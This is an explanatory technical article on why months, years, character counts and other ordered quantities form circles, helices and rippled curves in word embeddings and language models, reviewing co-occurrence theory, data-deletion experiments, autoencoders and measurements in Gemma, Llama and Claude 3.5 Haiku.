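For each gap between months, they plotted the average entry of M* and its spread across the pairs with that gap. The averages follow an exponential kernel closely, except at a gap of zero. The fitted formula adds up exponentials for every way around the calendar, since an article that mentions April and January may mean the January before, the one after or one in another year:

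C(Δ) = Σ exp(−|Δ + 2n|/σ), where n runs over all whole numbers and a full year has length 2.

This kernel is steepest near a gap of zero and levels off at half a year.

Before fitting an exponential to the data on years, Karkada and colleagues also shifted the measured values of M* by a constant, because M* is negative for some pairs of years and an exponential is always positive. Centring removes this constant. They used the years from 1700 to 2020 and report that other start and end years give the same kind of curve.

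The exponential shape applies to M* but would not hold exactly for PMI. If M* falls from 1.6 to 0.8 to 0.4, PMI falls from 2.20 to 0.85 to 0.41, with a steeper drop at first.

Karkada and colleagues describe the month fit as excellent but judge it from plots. Storan and colleagues measured the symmetry using text8, a much smaller extract of Wikipedia with 17 million words and about 3,000 mentions of each month. They replaced each entry of the month matrix with the average over all pairs of months the same distance apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variance. This figure measures how strongly co-occurrence depends on distance, whatever the form of the kernel.

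The symmetry is only approximate. Exact symmetry would make the eigenvalues in each pair of waves equal, but the two waves with one cycle a year have eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the two with two cycles have 0.88 and 0.76. The typical angle between successive months is 31° in the first plane and 66° in the second, compared with predictions of 30° and 60°. After Storan and colleagues rotated the predicted points in each plane to fit the measured ones, the average cosine similarity between each month's predicted and measured positions was 0.96. With the month labels shuffled, it was 0.35.

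Once the counts have fixed σ, the theory has no free parameters left to adjust the frequencies of the waves or their relative strengths. Months lie on a circle, where every translation-symmetric kernel gives whole-number frequencies, so the relative strengths are the better test of the exponential kernel. In the case of years, the frequencies also depend on σ. Karkada and colleagues find that the predicted frequencies and relative strengths are right but, as noted earlier, the predicted overall size is usually wrong.

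### Where the counts break the pattern

The diagonal of M* reflects how often a word such as "April" occurs twice within 16 words. This depends on writers' habits as well as on the season, so it need not follow the exponential. As shown earlier, this mismatch does not change the waves or their order.

"May" causes a larger problem because it is also a common verb. The verb raises the word's overall frequency but seldom appears near months, so the word's co-occurrence with other months falls relative to chance. In text8, Storan and colleagues counted 19,115 occurrences of "may", about six times as many as for other months. They kept only those with a digit just before, two digits just after or another month alongside, which left 3,129, or 16%. If the month occurs near "June" ten times as often as expected by chance, and the verb exactly as often as expected, the ratio for the two senses together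 is 0.16 × 10 + 0.84 × 1, or about 2.5, and M* drops from 1.64 to about 0.85. Filtering out the verb raised the average match with theory from 0.90 to 0.96. Karkada and colleagues instead left "May" out when they computed the principal components.

The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute them to the many Wikipedia articles about wartime events, which set the war years apart from other years and so weaken the symmetry. This is plausible, and one could test it directly by removing those articles and checking whether the kinks disappear.

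A more basic difficulty is that M* has negative eigenvalues, which no similarity matrix can have. For Wikipedia, they make up about half of the total. word2vec can still reproduce M* because it uses separate word and context vectors, but the similarities between word vectors then differ from the entries of M*.

A case with only two words shows the effect. Suppose M* is 1 for the pair and 0 for each word with itself. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the vectors

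word 1: (1, 1)/√2, word 2: (1, −1)/√2

context 1: (1, −1)/√2, context 2: (1, 1)/√2

reproduce it exactly. The word vector of word 1 has an inner product of 1 with the context vector of word 2 and of 0 with its own context vector. But the two word vectors are at right angles, although the words often occur together. Their similarity matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1, the same as those of M* with the minus sign removed.

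The hidden-season model can also produce negative eigenvalues once we take the logarithm. K itself has none, because its Fourier coefficients are squares. But in the ski example, log(1 + K) contains the term −0.027 cos(60° × Δ), so the waves with two cycles a year have a negative eigenvalue.

To repair the theory, Karkada and colleagues split M* into a positive part M⁺ and a negative part M⁻, so that M* = M⁺ − M⁻. They assume that each part has translation symmetry with its own kernel. The similarity matrix of the word vectors is then M⁺ + M⁻, which also depends only on distance. For values on a circle, only the strengths of the waves change. In Wikipedia, the month and year entries of both parts show roughly the expected pattern.

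The predictions get the overall size wrong because they use a kernel fitted to the difference between the two parts. Fitting to the sum would be more accurate, but it requires an eigendecomposition of the full matrix for all 25,000 words. Fitting to the difference requires only counts for the months or years, so Karkada and colleagues kept this simpler method for their main predictions.

Stretching all the word vectors in some direction and shrinking the context vectors to match leaves every inner product between the two sets unchanged. The counts alone therefore don't determine whether the months lie on a circle or an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues resolve this by adding the assumption that the context vectors start training as a rotated copy of the word vectors.

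### Maps, chords and stars

In the two-dimensional case described earlier, the map of the 48 contiguous US states, the leading patterns in the word vectors resembled those predicted from distance alone. The prediction set the similarity of two states to 10 exp(−d/20), where d is their distance in degrees, corrected for the shorter degrees of longitude. Karkada and colleagues chose the constants 10 and 20 by eye instead of fitting them to the counts, though they report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on the choice. The similarity matrices of the embeddings clearly contain other information, and low-dimensional word vectors reflect the map more faithfully than high-dimensional ones. The match suggests that distance strongly influences how often states occur together, but it is a weaker test than those for months and years, which used measured kernels.

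Storan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to symmetries other than translation. In one example, they use chords in place of words and count how often the 24 major and minor triads occur close together in 371 Bach chorales. These statistics change little when every chord moves up or down by the same interval, or when every chord is turned upside down, which exchanges major and minor. A matrix that exactly obeys both symmetries accounts for 82% of the variance.

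The chord vectors also show that the slowest wave does not always come first. The leading plane arranges the chords in the circle of fifths, where each step is seven semitones. In semitone order, the major chords go around that circle five times, and so do the minor chords. The usual order of waves depends on similarity falling with distance, but in the chorales, chords a semitone apart are not the most strongly associated.

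Ordinary text need not reflect the positions of stars in the sky. In text8, Storan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between M* for pairs of celestial objects and the cosine of the angle between them, because the names mostly appear with other meanings. They then tested 24 astronomy books for this correlation and kept the four that passed a significance test, all star-observing guides. These guides, with 131,000 words in total, gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.45. The objects' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled labels.

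Selecting the books by this test favours a positive result, and about one of 24 books would pass by chance at a 5% threshold. Still, the contrast with text8 shows that a real distance between things produces the symmetry only if people write about them in a way that follows that distance.

### From word vectors to language models

The proofs apply to word embeddings, which learn only from pair counts. A language model also uses the order and context of words, so its vector for "April" changes with the sentence. No theorem shows that a language model's internal vectors factorize M*. Karkada and colleagues extend their explanation to language models because the curves there, including those they found in Google's Gemma 2 2B, look like the curves in word embeddings. Storan and colleagues call this extension an empirical premise.

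Some independent evidence supports the idea that the waves come from correlations between pairs of tokens. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned these correlations before more complicated patterns. If later training builds on this early structure, the waves could persist. But a task that rewards the same shape could also produce them.

Even for years, the two settings don't correspond exactly. In the Wikipedia counts, "1923" is a single word with its own row in the matrix. The Gemma 2 2B tokenizer splits it into four digits, so the model has no single learned input vector for the year. Its later layers have to combine the digits to represent 1923, and the theory does not cover that step.

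The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is even harder to explain this way, although Karkada and colleagues include it among the examples that motivated their work. The model has to work out the number of characters so far in a line from the lengths of the preceding tokens. This count is not a word in the text, so there is no P_ij for a count of 42 and a count of 43. The numerals "42" and "43" do have co-occurrence statistics, but these reflect how people write about numbers and have no obvious connection with line length.

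A similar argument might work with a different statistic. For example, a line that has reached 42 characters is likely to continue in almost the same way as one that has reached 43, with a nearly equal chance of a line break, and this could make the representations of the two counts similar. Karkada and colleagues do not derive this, and Gurnee and colleagues assume in their constructions that neighbouring counts are similar.

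## What happens when the data or the training are altered

Karkada and colleagues erased the counts of how often pairs of months appear near each other in their Wikipedia data, and the months still formed a circle, so the circle doesn't depend on those counts.

### Deleting the month pairs

The researchers started from the full matrix M* for 25,000 words. For every pair of months, including each month with itself, they set the co-occurrence to the level chance predicts, P_ij = P_i P_j. This sets a 12 × 12 block of M* to zero, which is 144 of its 625 million entries. They left the counts between months and other words unchanged, then computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the edited matrix.

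The months still lie on a circle in calendar order in the first two principal components, which Karkada and colleagues again computed without "May". The similarity matrix of the new vectors closely matches the original month counts, even though the edited matrix no longer contains those counts.

Karkada and colleagues summarize the change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the edit removes only the direct link between months. Deleting the sentences would also lower the counts between months and every other word in those sentences. Like their other tests on Wikipedia, this one involves no training on altered text. According to Karkada and colleagues, an older experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2020) did delete all sentences containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the resulting word vectors still completed analogies with those words.

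If the inner products of the word vectors matched the edited matrix exactly, each month would have zero similarity to itself, so its vector would be at the origin. But the vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, 4% of the maximum, so they can fit only the strongest patterns in the matrix, and the block of zeros is too small to be one of them. Separate context vectors also allow a word's entry with itself to be zero without putting its vector at the origin. In the earlier two-word example, M* was zero for each word with itself, yet both word vectors had length one.

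### Rebuilding the circle from other words

To find out where the surviving circle comes from, Karkada and colleagues built much smaller matrices. One contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros for all the month pairs. The months still formed a circle in the right order, now including "May". When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months lost their order. There were more number words than seasonal words, but their counts with the months showed no seasonal pattern.

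Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by scoring how closely each word's vector aligned with the vectors of the months, giving month m a phase of 30° × m. A high score means that the word aligns with one part of the year more than the rest. This selection makes the test somewhat easier because it uses the calendar order that the test is supposed to recover. Randomly chosen words are a fairer check, and they also reduce the error as their number grows, though more slowly.

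The 100 most seasonal words gave a very accurate reconstruction. With H helpers drawn from this group, the error fell roughly as 1/√H, so going from 25 to 100 helpers would halve it.

### Why the deletion has so little effect

An eigenvector v of M* with eigenvalue λ satisfies, for each word i,

v(i) = (1/λ) × Σ M*_ij v(j),

where the sum runs over all words j. The coordinate of "December" is thus a weighted sum of the coordinates of every word in the vocabulary, and its co-occurrences supply the weights. Deleting the month pairs removes twelve terms from this sum. If hundreds of other words have a season, the terms that remain still put December in winter.

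Karkada and colleagues make the argument precise with their hidden-season model. Suppose N words are spread evenly over the year. The eigenvalue of each seasonal wave is a sum over all N words, so the eigenvalues and the gaps between different ones grow in proportion to N, while the deleted block stays the same size. As in the earlier bound, the shift in the eigenvectors depends on the size of the change relative to the gap, so it shrinks towards zero as N grows.

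The example with "ski" and "beach" can be solved exactly if we approximate the PMI of two words by 0.32 cos(30° × Δ), where Δ is their separation in months. For N words, the leading eigenvalue is then 0.16N. If the helper words are evenly spaced around the year, deleting the month pairs shrinks the circle of months without distorting it.

| Helper words | 0 | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
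| Leading eigenvalue before deletion | 1.92 | 3.84 | 21.1 | 194 |
| Size of the deleted block | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Radius of the months' circle, relative to before | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

This example has no noise, and its error shrinks as 1/H. The slower rate of 1/√H in the Wikipedia data is typical of averaging independent errors. Each seasonal word probably has quirks that misplace the months slightly, and these partly cancel when there are many words.

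The same bound gives the fast waves less protection than the slow pair, so the deletion test is stronger evidence about the circle than about the ripples.

The result means that two months don't have to appear near each other for co-occurrence to produce the circle; it is enough that they appear near the same other words. Direct counts between months may still contribute when they are present. The experiment doesn't show that the circle would disappear if the seasonal pattern were missing from the whole vocabulary. The test with number words covers only 29 words. A stronger test would rearrange the counts between months and all other words to fit a scrambled calendar, then check whether the months on the circle follow the new order.

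### Compressing correlated words

Word embeddings have similarity built into their target. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied small autoencoders, whose target contains no similarity at all. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs multiplies a list f of d features by a matrix W to get m numbers, and reconstructs the list as

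ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. Each feature has a column of W as its representation vector, so WᵀW is the similarity matrix. Before the ReLU, the reconstructed value of feature i is

|w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i,

where the sum runs over the other features.

Researchers usually treat this sum as noise the network must suppress, although *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that correlated features sometimes merge in a way that hints at "PCA-like behavior". Prieto and colleagues show that the sum can help when features occur together. If "December" is present in a passage, it raises the reconstructed value of "Christmas", which is probably there too. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

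They first used twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. Without the ReLU, the network learned the leading m principal components, as theory predicts. With it, the arrangement depended on m:

| Dimensions available (m) | Fewer than 6 | 6 to 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the twelve features | Circle, as in PCA | Pairs pointing in opposite directions | All at right angles |

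Six dimensions are enough to give each pair of opposite features its own axis. An active feature then pushes the opposite feature's value below zero, and the ReLU removes this error by setting the value to zero. The same correlations can therefore produce a circle or no circle, depending on how much the network has to compress the features.

Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours the circle because the PCA-like solution that produces it has a smaller sum. For d features in m dimensions, that sum is m, while the opposite-pair solution has a sum of about d, or one unit per feature. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sums are 1,000 and about 10,000.

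Prieto and colleagues then trained networks on Wikipedia text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. At 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. In networks with more dimensions, the directions for the months were closer to perpendicular and no longer formed a circle, while the Roman numerals I to X still kept their order. Some words did not follow the PCA-like pattern. In an 800-dimensional network, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 required a nonlinear step.

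In the theory of word embeddings, adding dimensions adds the higher-frequency waves of a fixed curve, but in an autoencoder it weakens the curve. An autoencoder's ideal solution reconstructs every word independently, so its representations of the months resemble one another only when it has too few dimensions to do that.

The linear autoencoder also gives every wave it keeps the same strength, because its solution is a projection, whereas word embeddings keep the strengths set by the counts. If a projection keeps only the two slowest pairs of waves for twelve months, the cosine similarities between months zero to six apart are 1, 0.68, 0, −0.50, −0.50, −0.18 and 0, which is strong ringing. The month plot from Prieto and colleagues shows only two components, where both accounts predict a circle. The strengths of the later components would help to distinguish the two accounts.

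### A map without co-occurrence

Prieto and colleagues also produced an ordered shape from inputs with no correlations. They trained a network to give the relative position of two US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of the 1,000 most populous cities appeared only once across the training and validation data, so nearby cities did not appear together more often than distant ones.

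The network still learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode these coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%, roughly the same as guessing among four quadrants. Here the shape must come from the task, since the network can easily compare positions by subtracting their coordinates.

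### A count curve that forms during training

The character count in a line of text is a similar case. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width.

An ordered one-dimensional curve for the character count emerged suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Chaudhari also removed the subspace containing the count at different stages of training. This had no effect early on, but as the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace increased the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a line break.

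The transition may be sudden because training is escaping from a saddle, a nearly flat region of the loss with a downhill direction that is hard to find. Chaudhari finds signs of this in how the weights change. During the transition, the updates to the attention weights involve only a few directions, and starting from smaller weights makes the transition slower.

The matching times alone are weak evidence, because a third change in the network could produce both the curve and the accuracy. The removal test is more informative because it was harmless early in training, so the later damage is not just a general effect of deleting directions. But the test removes all information about the count along with the shape of the curve, so it shows that the model relies on the count and leaves open whether the bends matter. The task is also simpler than the one Claude 3.5 Haiku solves, because the line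 width is fixed and the network doesn't have to compare the count with a width that changes from text to text.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to bring its character-count vectors closer to an ideal curve, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. A similar experiment on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. Copying the improved coordinates into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, so most of the benefit came from other changes made during training.

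### Grids and rings in a prompt

One can also change the statistics without changing any weights, by putting them in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (*In-Context Learning of Representations*, 2025) assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" to random positions on a 4 × 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on this grid, written as a sequence of words in which each is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. For each word, they averaged its vectors from the latest 50 tokens.

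Once the walk was long enough, the first two principal components showed the grid. When Park and colleagues instead placed the words on a ring and listed random pairs of neighbours, the components showed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in the early layers but ended up on opposite sides of the ring, matching their assigned positions. The usual meanings of the words can't explain these shapes, because the researchers assigned the positions at random.

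To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of linked words:

E = Σ |h_i − h_j|², summed over all linked pairs i and j.

The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved rapidly. Giving every word the same vector would reduce the energy to zero, so Park and colleagues consider only vectors that stay spread out over several dimensions. They prove that if such vectors minimize the energy, their leading two components are the two non-constant patterns that vary most slowly across the graph. On a ring, these are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle.

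On the grid, the slowest patterns are half-cycle cosines along the two sides. The four positions on a side have coordinates proportional to −0.92, −0.38, 0.38 and 0.92, so the middle gap is about 40% wider than the outer ones. Park and colleagues saw grids with wide centres and narrow edges, which they attributed to a random walk visiting the inner words more often. But their energy argument predicts the same distortion even if all words are equally frequent. Karkada and colleagues also derive this distortion for a grid with open edges, and they suggest that the model calculates co-occurrences within the prompt and does something like factorizing them. Testing prompts in which every word appears equally often would show how much frequency contributes.

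The seven weekdays gave a more mixed result, because the model already places them on a ring. Park and colleagues linked them in a new ring that joined non-neighbouring days. The leading two components still showed the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. But if every link skips ahead by three days, the new ring is exactly the wave that makes two cycles a week, and the model may already have had this harmonic before it read the prompt. Comparing the same components with and without the walk would show whether it did. The model did learn to predict the new links, so the prompt had some effect.

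Later work suggests that these shapes are less stable and less useful than they appear in the plots. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that for some combinations of model and graph, the structure forms early and then degrades. It also reports that models struggle to use the representations they learn in context. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) proposes adding worked examples to the prompt to help models use them.

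### Changing the kernel itself

Replacing a grid with a ring changes which values are neighbours. A more precise test of the theory would keep the values and their order fixed and change only how quickly similarity falls with distance, then compare the strengths of the resulting waves with those the theory predicts. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment on a language model.

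The closest match is *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (2025), which tests general methods for learning representations on two artificial kernels, one built from sine waves and the other from Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal on an interval. Two of the three methods recovered the right functions in both cases, so changing the kernel changed the learned coordinates from waves to polynomials. Karkada and colleagues cite two related results with synthetic data. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear model on a periodic lattice, and it learned a circle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on graphs, and the transformers learned shapes that follow the graphs' leading eigenvectors.

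A small experiment could test the effect of the kernel's shape directly by training the same network on two sets of generated text, using invented words whose co-occurrence follows an exponential kernel in one set and a Gaussian kernel in the other. With the widths used in the earlier comparison, the squared amplitude of the third harmonic should be 15% of that of the first under the exponential kernel and 5% under the Gaussian.

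The deletion test shows that the months' circle doesn't require the month pairs, which we couldn't learn from a well-fitting formula. But so far researchers have altered the data or the training mainly in word-count matrices, autoencoders and small transformers. The grid experiments use a much larger model but change only its prompt, and Todd and colleagues adjusted a model after its main training. A large language model learns from direct co-occurrence, indirect co-occurrence and the demands of prediction at once. Measuring how much each contributes to its curves would require training such a model from scratch on altered text.

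## What is measured inside trained language models

One of the first rippled curves found in a language model represents a token's position in the prompt. GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, which it adds to the vector of the token at that position. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia (2023) plotted these position vectors along their first three principal components and saw a helix. Gurnee and colleagues also count this among the earliest observations of ringing. Because the vectors represent positions rather than words, counts of word pairs can't explain their shape.

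Gibson (2025) found that in three sizes of GPT-2, the vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions. Translation symmetry requires equal lengths, so the later positions come closer to satisfying it. Gibson suggests that the lengths stay steady because this reduces the effect of the rescaling step in each layer.

Other early cases came from images and words. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that fill gaps in the known set. Together, these separate features cover a continuous range of angles. The ripples Gorton saw in curve detectors, mentioned earlier, are a separate finding. In language models, Engels and colleagues found loops for weekdays and months and curved paths for years.

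### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most thorough measurements concern the character count. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. A token's count is the number of characters since the last line break, including its own. They averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 mean vectors.

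Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of these means. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and like a more complicated twist in the next three.

The 95% is a share of the variance between the means. Averaging removes most of what distinguishes tokens with the same count, such as their meaning, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the residual stream's total variance comes from the count. The means also include anything else that changes with the count. A count of 140 occurs only in text with lines at least that wide, so its mean also reflects whatever the model represents about wide lines.

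The same curve appears as a family of sparse features. Gurnee and colleagues picked out ten features, from a dictionary of ten million, whose average activity varies strongly and smoothly with the count. Each is active over a limited range, such as about 35 to 55 for one and about 45 to 65 for another. At most counts two features are active, and as the count rises one fades while the next grows. Their weighted sum therefore shifts gradually from one feature's direction to the next. A curve rebuilt from these ten features alone nearly matches the 150 means, with slight kinks at the feature directions.

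Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with similar ranges, so the tiling isn't specific to one dictionary. Some features depend on the line width. Of three that cover counts from roughly 20 to 45, one is active at all widths, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active at the end of a line.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count. A plot of the probes' average responses against the true count shows a bright diagonal with two faint bands on each side. Probes tend to exaggerate ringing, as the five-wave readout in the eight-point example did, because training makes them suppress their responses to counts near the one they detect. But the mean vectors and the feature directions show similar bands, so the probes didn't create the ringing.

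Sines and cosines come within 10% of the variance that principal components explain. Gurnee and colleagues consider this close, given that plain waves can't capture how resolution coarsens at higher counts. But the fit only modestly supports translation symmetry, since slow waves fit almost any smooth curve well. Fitting the same number of polynomials would show whether waves do better than other smooth functions.

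The model represents other quantities with similar curves. Gurnee and colleagues studied the number of characters left in the line, up to 40, and found that two components capture 92% of the variance. The curves for table row and column numbers show ringing and the baseball-seam shape. Token lengths from 1 to 14 form a loop in two components and oscillate in a third, and the three together capture 70% of the variance. The token-length curve is already in the embedding matrix, the model's table of input vectors, so the model doesn't need to compute it from context.

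### Sharper peaks in later layers

The count curve changes across the network's layers. Gurnee and colleagues trained separate probes after each of the first four layers. With each layer, the main peak of the response became narrower and the secondary peaks higher.

A loop with only two frequencies shows how these changes are connected. Let the wave with two cycles have s times the squared amplitude of the wave with one cycle. The cosine similarity of two values separated by an angle δ is then

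(cos δ + s cos 2δ) / (1 + s).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this function rings only if s is greater than ¼.

| Relative squared amplitude of the faster wave (s) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle at which similarity reaches zero | 77° | 69° | 60° |
| Lowest similarity | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Similarity on the opposite side | −0.60 | −0.33 | 0 |

Strengthening the faster wave narrows the peak and raises the ring without adding dimensions. The changes in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore suggest that the faster waves gain strength from layer to layer.

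The curve forms while the model is still working out the count. The output of each important attention head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs curves. Predictions from five of these heads explain 93% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.93), and predictions from eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

Better estimates of the character count could strengthen the fast waves even if the underlying curve stayed the same. If the model's estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the mean vector for a given count averages over nearby points on the curve, which weakens fast waves more than slow ones. For bell-shaped errors on a loop of 150 values, a typical error of 10 characters reduces the three-cycle wave to 45% of its amplitude, and a typical error of 5 characters reduces it to 82%.

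### The same count in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a reproduction on five model families with public weights. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, tested whether each model predicted the line breaks, and looked for the character count in its residual stream.

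Model families differ widely in how well they predict line breaks. The four sizes of GPT-2 scored 12.3% to 19.7%, while the Gemma 2 models scored 71.1% to 78.1%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the small Pythia-410m scored 63.8% and the much larger GPT-2 XL 19.7%. T-Tech suspects that training data contributes to the differences, because some models may have been trained on far more wrapped text than others.

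| Model | Layer with the best linear probe | R² of that probe | Variance of the means in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve for the count, but the curve differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three components are usually enough, and the fourth to sixth look less regular. The count is also easiest to read in later layers, and the linear probes are less accurate.

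The accuracy of a linear probe for the count is a poor guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia-160m has a slightly better probe than Pythia-410m but predicted only 36.1% of the line breaks correctly. Every Gemma 3 model in the test scored at least 63.9%, although the probe for the 4B version has an R² below 0.5.

The single line width may account for some of the differences. When every line has about 150 characters, the count and the number of characters left add up to about 150, so a curve for one looks like a curve for the other. The original study used 28 widths, which partly separates the two.

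T-Tech also measured how the curve turns in the plane of the first two principal components. In Llama 3.1-8B the angle changes by 1.94° per position on average, and 99.2% of the steps turn in the same direction. The figures for Qwen3-8B are almost the same. In GPT-2 only 57.7% of the steps turn the same way, little better than chance. Whether a curve turns clockwise or counterclockwise has no meaning, because PCA leaves the sign of each axis arbitrary and flipping one axis reverses the rotation. T-Tech nevertheless treats the opposite rotation in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 as a difference between models.

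A straight-line fit to the angle gives a period of about 155 positions in the three stronger models, which T-Tech notes is close to the line width. A curve made of slow waves tends to give a period like this anyway, because its slowest waves complete about one cycle over whatever range is analyzed. Repeating the fit on only the first 100 positions would show whether the period comes from the model or from the choice of range.

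The average step is more informative. At 1.94° per position, it adds up to only about 290° over the whole line, so the two ends of the curve don't meet, as expected for an open scale. The exponential kernel on an open line gives a similar horseshoe, which turns through about 250° for σ = 1 and 275° for σ = 0.3.

T-Tech found position features in public sparse autoencoders too. One feature in Llama 3.1-8B peaks near position 62 and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line. In both models, projecting the mean vectors onto the space spanned by the selected features barely changes the curve. This test is easier than the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a projection can combine the features with any weights, while Gurnee and colleagues used the features' actual activity. The automatic text descriptions of these features often omit their link to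 position.

### Months and years in Gemma 2 2B

Karkada and colleagues compared their theory's predictions with representations in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months form a circle and the years form an open curve, both much like the predicted shapes. They made this comparison by eye, and used word vectors trained on Wikipedia to test individual waves and probe errors.

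The similarity matrix for years also has bright bands parallel to the diagonal, because the tokenizer splits years into digits. Years that end in the same one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar vectors.

The digit bands stay at multiples of 10 and 100 years, whatever range one plots. They are easy to mistake for ringing caused by truncation, but that ringing produces broad bands whose spacing depends on the range of values and on how many waves the representation keeps.

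The digit bands are also compatible with translation symmetry. Two years share their last digit exactly when the gap between them is a multiple of 10, wherever they fall on the scale. The kernel has extra peaks at those gaps, which add waves with periods of ten years or ten years divided by a whole number. Because the kernel no longer falls steadily with distance, the slowest waves need not all come first.

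Tokenization affects the map of US states too. The leading component in Gemma 2 2B mainly separates states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others. Karkada and colleagues left this component out when they compared the remaining ones with geography.

A language model can use context to separate the month "May" from the verb, which a fixed word vector can't do. In the word-vector studies, researchers had to leave "May" out or filter the verb from the counts. When Karkada and colleagues gave the model only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is", the distortion faded as the vectors passed through the network. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this use of context.

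### Words on a scale

Words such as "bad", "decent" and "excellent" have an order but no agreed numerical values. Lukas Bongartz, in *Semantic Phonons*, treats them as atoms in a chain and borrows the waves that physicists use for vibrating crystals. For scales of quality, certainty and emotion, Bongartz assumes that meaning changes more slowly near both ends, so each wave must be flat there. The waves are then cosines, and the first two are cos θ and cos 2θ. Since

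cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1,

the words should lie on a parabola in the first two principal components.

Bongartz tested this in GloVe, a set of word vectors trained on web text, and in Gemma 2B, which predates Gemma 2 2B. The words fall near the parabola on all three scales, although their order along it doesn't always match their meaning.

Open scales usually form an arch, so this result gives little evidence about what happens at the ends. An exponential kernel gives the same cosines in the limit of large σ, without a separate assumption about the ends.

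Bongartz also placed units of storage, time and money on a logarithmic scale, where the waves should start from zero at the low end and be flat at the high end. The published formula is sin(nπu/2), where u runs from 0 to 1 along the scale. Only the waves with odd n are flat at u = 1, but most of the results from Gemma 2B fit n = 2 better, which breaks the assumed condition at the high end. The fit was also very flexible, because Bongartz searched the leading components for the best match and let the wave's amplitude, phase and offset vary, with only a few words on each scale.

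### Why a straight-line probe works on a curve

The linear probe for the character count, which has an R² of 0.985, computes a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates. If those coordinates are waves, the sum is a Fourier series for f(x) = x, cut off after the last wave in the representation.

For values from −1 to 1 on a closed loop, the series is

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

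The cosines are symmetric about zero and x is not, so they don't help. After R sine waves, the share of the variance that remains is

(6/π²) × (1/(R+1)² + 1/(R+2)² + …),

which is less than 0.61/R. The error falls slowly because x jumps from 1 back to −1 where the loop closes, and fitting a jump takes many fast waves.

An open line has no such jump. With a very wide kernel, the useful waves are sin(πx/2), sin(3πx/2) and so on. Their coefficients fall as the inverse square of the frequency, so the squared error falls roughly as 1/R³.

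| Sine waves available | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² on a closed loop | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
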